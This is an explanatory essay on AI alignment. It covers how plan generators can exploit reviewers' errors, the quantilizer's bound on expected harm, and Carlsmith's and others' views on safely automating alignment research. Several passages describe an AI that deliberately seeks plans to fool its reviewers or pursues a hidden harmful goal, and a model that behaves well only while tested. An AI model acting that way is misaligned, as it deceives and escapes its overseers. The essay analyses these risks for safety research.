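He compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about doing what she would *rate* as working hard, so he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The other cares about working hard. When he notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in class, he makes an excuse and walks away. He considers a few plans and picks one that seems good, without looking for the plan that he or his mother would rate highest.

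The second child can still make mistakes. For example, he might read about neuroscience and let a friend operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner accepts this, but says the child is not looking for such errors and would want to avoid them. An AI like this might never find the plans that would best fool its reviewers, even if it were able to.

Critics have two good replies. One reader argued that when an AI can neither copy what people already do nor learn by practice, it has to choose plans using a learned estimate of what is good. Errors in that estimate would matter just as errors in a reviewer's ratings do. The other reply is that developers would have to create the second kind of system and recognise it. Turner notes that rewarding an AI according to a grader's scores need not make high scores its goal, but training can still reinforce whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

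People can also reintroduce the search at a later stage. If they collect plans from a thousand well-motivated systems and adopt the one that reviewers rate highest, they are themselves selecting for reviewers' errors.

### Stumbling on errors and aiming for them

Armstrong's story contains two kinds of generator, which need different premises. The undirected search happens to find plans that fool the reviewers, while the malicious AI deliberately looks for them.

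| Premise | If the generator stumbles | If the generator aims |
|---|---|---|
| The search is broad | Needed, unless bad plans that pass are common | Not needed |
| Reviewers approve some bad plans | Needed | Needed |
| The search can reach them | By luck or through feedback | By knowing how reviewers judge |
| They rate at least as highly as good plans | Needed when reviewers take the top-rated plan | The generator can design them to |
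| The generator wants approval, or has a hidden goal | Not needed | Needed |

A generator that can predict its reviewers' judgments well may need to write only one plan to exploit their errors. Limiting the number of plans, or accepting the first good one, therefore helps much less against a generator that aims for approval. Turner objects that a capable AI need not aim for approval, and this objection applies mainly to this case.

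A generator that aims for approval may have no harmful goal, and it may write a good plan when that is the easiest way to get a high rating. A generator with a hidden harmful goal is more dangerous because it looks for plans that are both convincing and bad. In that case, evidence about the generator's goals matters as much as the quality of the review.

### Choosing at random from trusted plans

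Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, from a 2016 workshop paper, limits the damage from bad plans even if reviewers miss some. It starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those people would ordinarily come up with, ranks them by estimated value, and chooses at random from the top share *q* (the top 1% if *q* = 0.01).

Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *c*(*a*) be its harm, which may be unknown but is never negative. Choosing only from the top share *q* multiplies the probabilities there by 1/*q*, so that they add up to 1, and makes all other probabilities zero. The chance *P*(*a*) of choosing any given plan is therefore at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all plans gives

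expected harm = Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The last sum is the expected harm of a plan drawn from the trusted distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the limit as 10 times this harm for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01. If plans drawn from the trusted distribution cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most one time in ten thousand. This limit holds however wrong the ranking is, and the quantilizer reaches it if every disastrous plan is ranked in the top 1%.

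Drawing 100 plans from the trusted source and taking the top-rated one gives the same guarantee. The chosen plan cannot do more harm than all 100 plans combined, and their combined harm is on average 100 times that of a single plan.

No method that meets the bound for every possible pattern of harm gets a higher average estimated value than a quantilizer. A method that chose some plan with a probability above *γ*(*a*)/*q* would break the bound if all the harm came from that plan. The best policy is to give the top-rated plans as much probability as this limit allows.

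The guarantee depends on how rarely plans from the trusted distribution lead to disaster. If one in a hundred does, the bound for *q* = 0.01 is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Developers also need a way to sample plans from the distribution. They could use a language model that imitates people, but the guarantee would be weaker if the model produced any dangerous plans more often than people do.

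The bound also holds only for a single choice. If a quantilizer makes *k* choices separately and the harm depends on their combination, the factor can reach (1/*q*)^*k*. With *q* = 0.01, three choices can give a factor of a million. Taylor gives the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Each choice is ordinary, but a million of them could spell out the code of a dangerous AI, which another computer then runs. The factor returns to 1/*q* if the quantilizer chooses the whole sequence at once, or if the harms of separate choices are guaranteed to be additive.

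A ranking can also underestimate a plan by missing its benefits. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the demonstrations are good enough and the ranking overestimates performance. If the ranking underestimates performance, copying people or taking the top-rated plan can have a better guarantee.

The main drawback of a quantilizer is that it rarely chooses plans that people rarely think of. If the trusted distribution contains the needed plan one time in a trillion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it at most one time in ten billion. Lowering *q* far enough to choose it reliably would allow up to a trillion times the harm expected from sampling the trusted distribution. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for doing somewhat better than people on tasks they can already do fairly safely.

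### Research that nobody can score

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith asked which kinds of research people could trust AI to do. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. What he calls normal science produces experiments and mathematics that others can test. In *conceptual research*, which includes philosophy and forecasts about the far future, people can judge a result only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree.

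Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because experiments expose many mistakes. He worries more about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or combining many kinds of evidence into one judgement of whether a system is safe. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. Carlsmith agreed that scientists need conceptual thinking, but replied that they can test its results against experiments.

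When reviewers can't judge the research itself, Carlsmith suggests they also examine the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because they assume the suspect could not have made it all up. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith therefore aims first for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and leaves superintelligence for later.

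He would then use automated experiments to improve the reviewing. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. To learn how a model behaves on problems too hard to check, they could train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. This last method could fail if the model deliberately behaved well during the tests.

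Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, even about AI with no hidden goal, because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For instance, an agent writing a test of whether a model secretly works against its developers might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. This is the stumbling case, and here much of the search happens through training.

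They also argue that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if each study in it is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are misleading whenever it is false, that chance is at least 5%. AI agents with the same training may share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

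Breaking an assessment into smaller questions can make it easier to review. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't include a way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. Later experiments usually correct a wrong judgement in physics, but in alignment research developers may discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

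One proposal is to measure what reviewers miss. One team would use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would look for them with AI help. This would give a false positive rate for planted errors, but the rate could be higher for errors that neither team would recognise.
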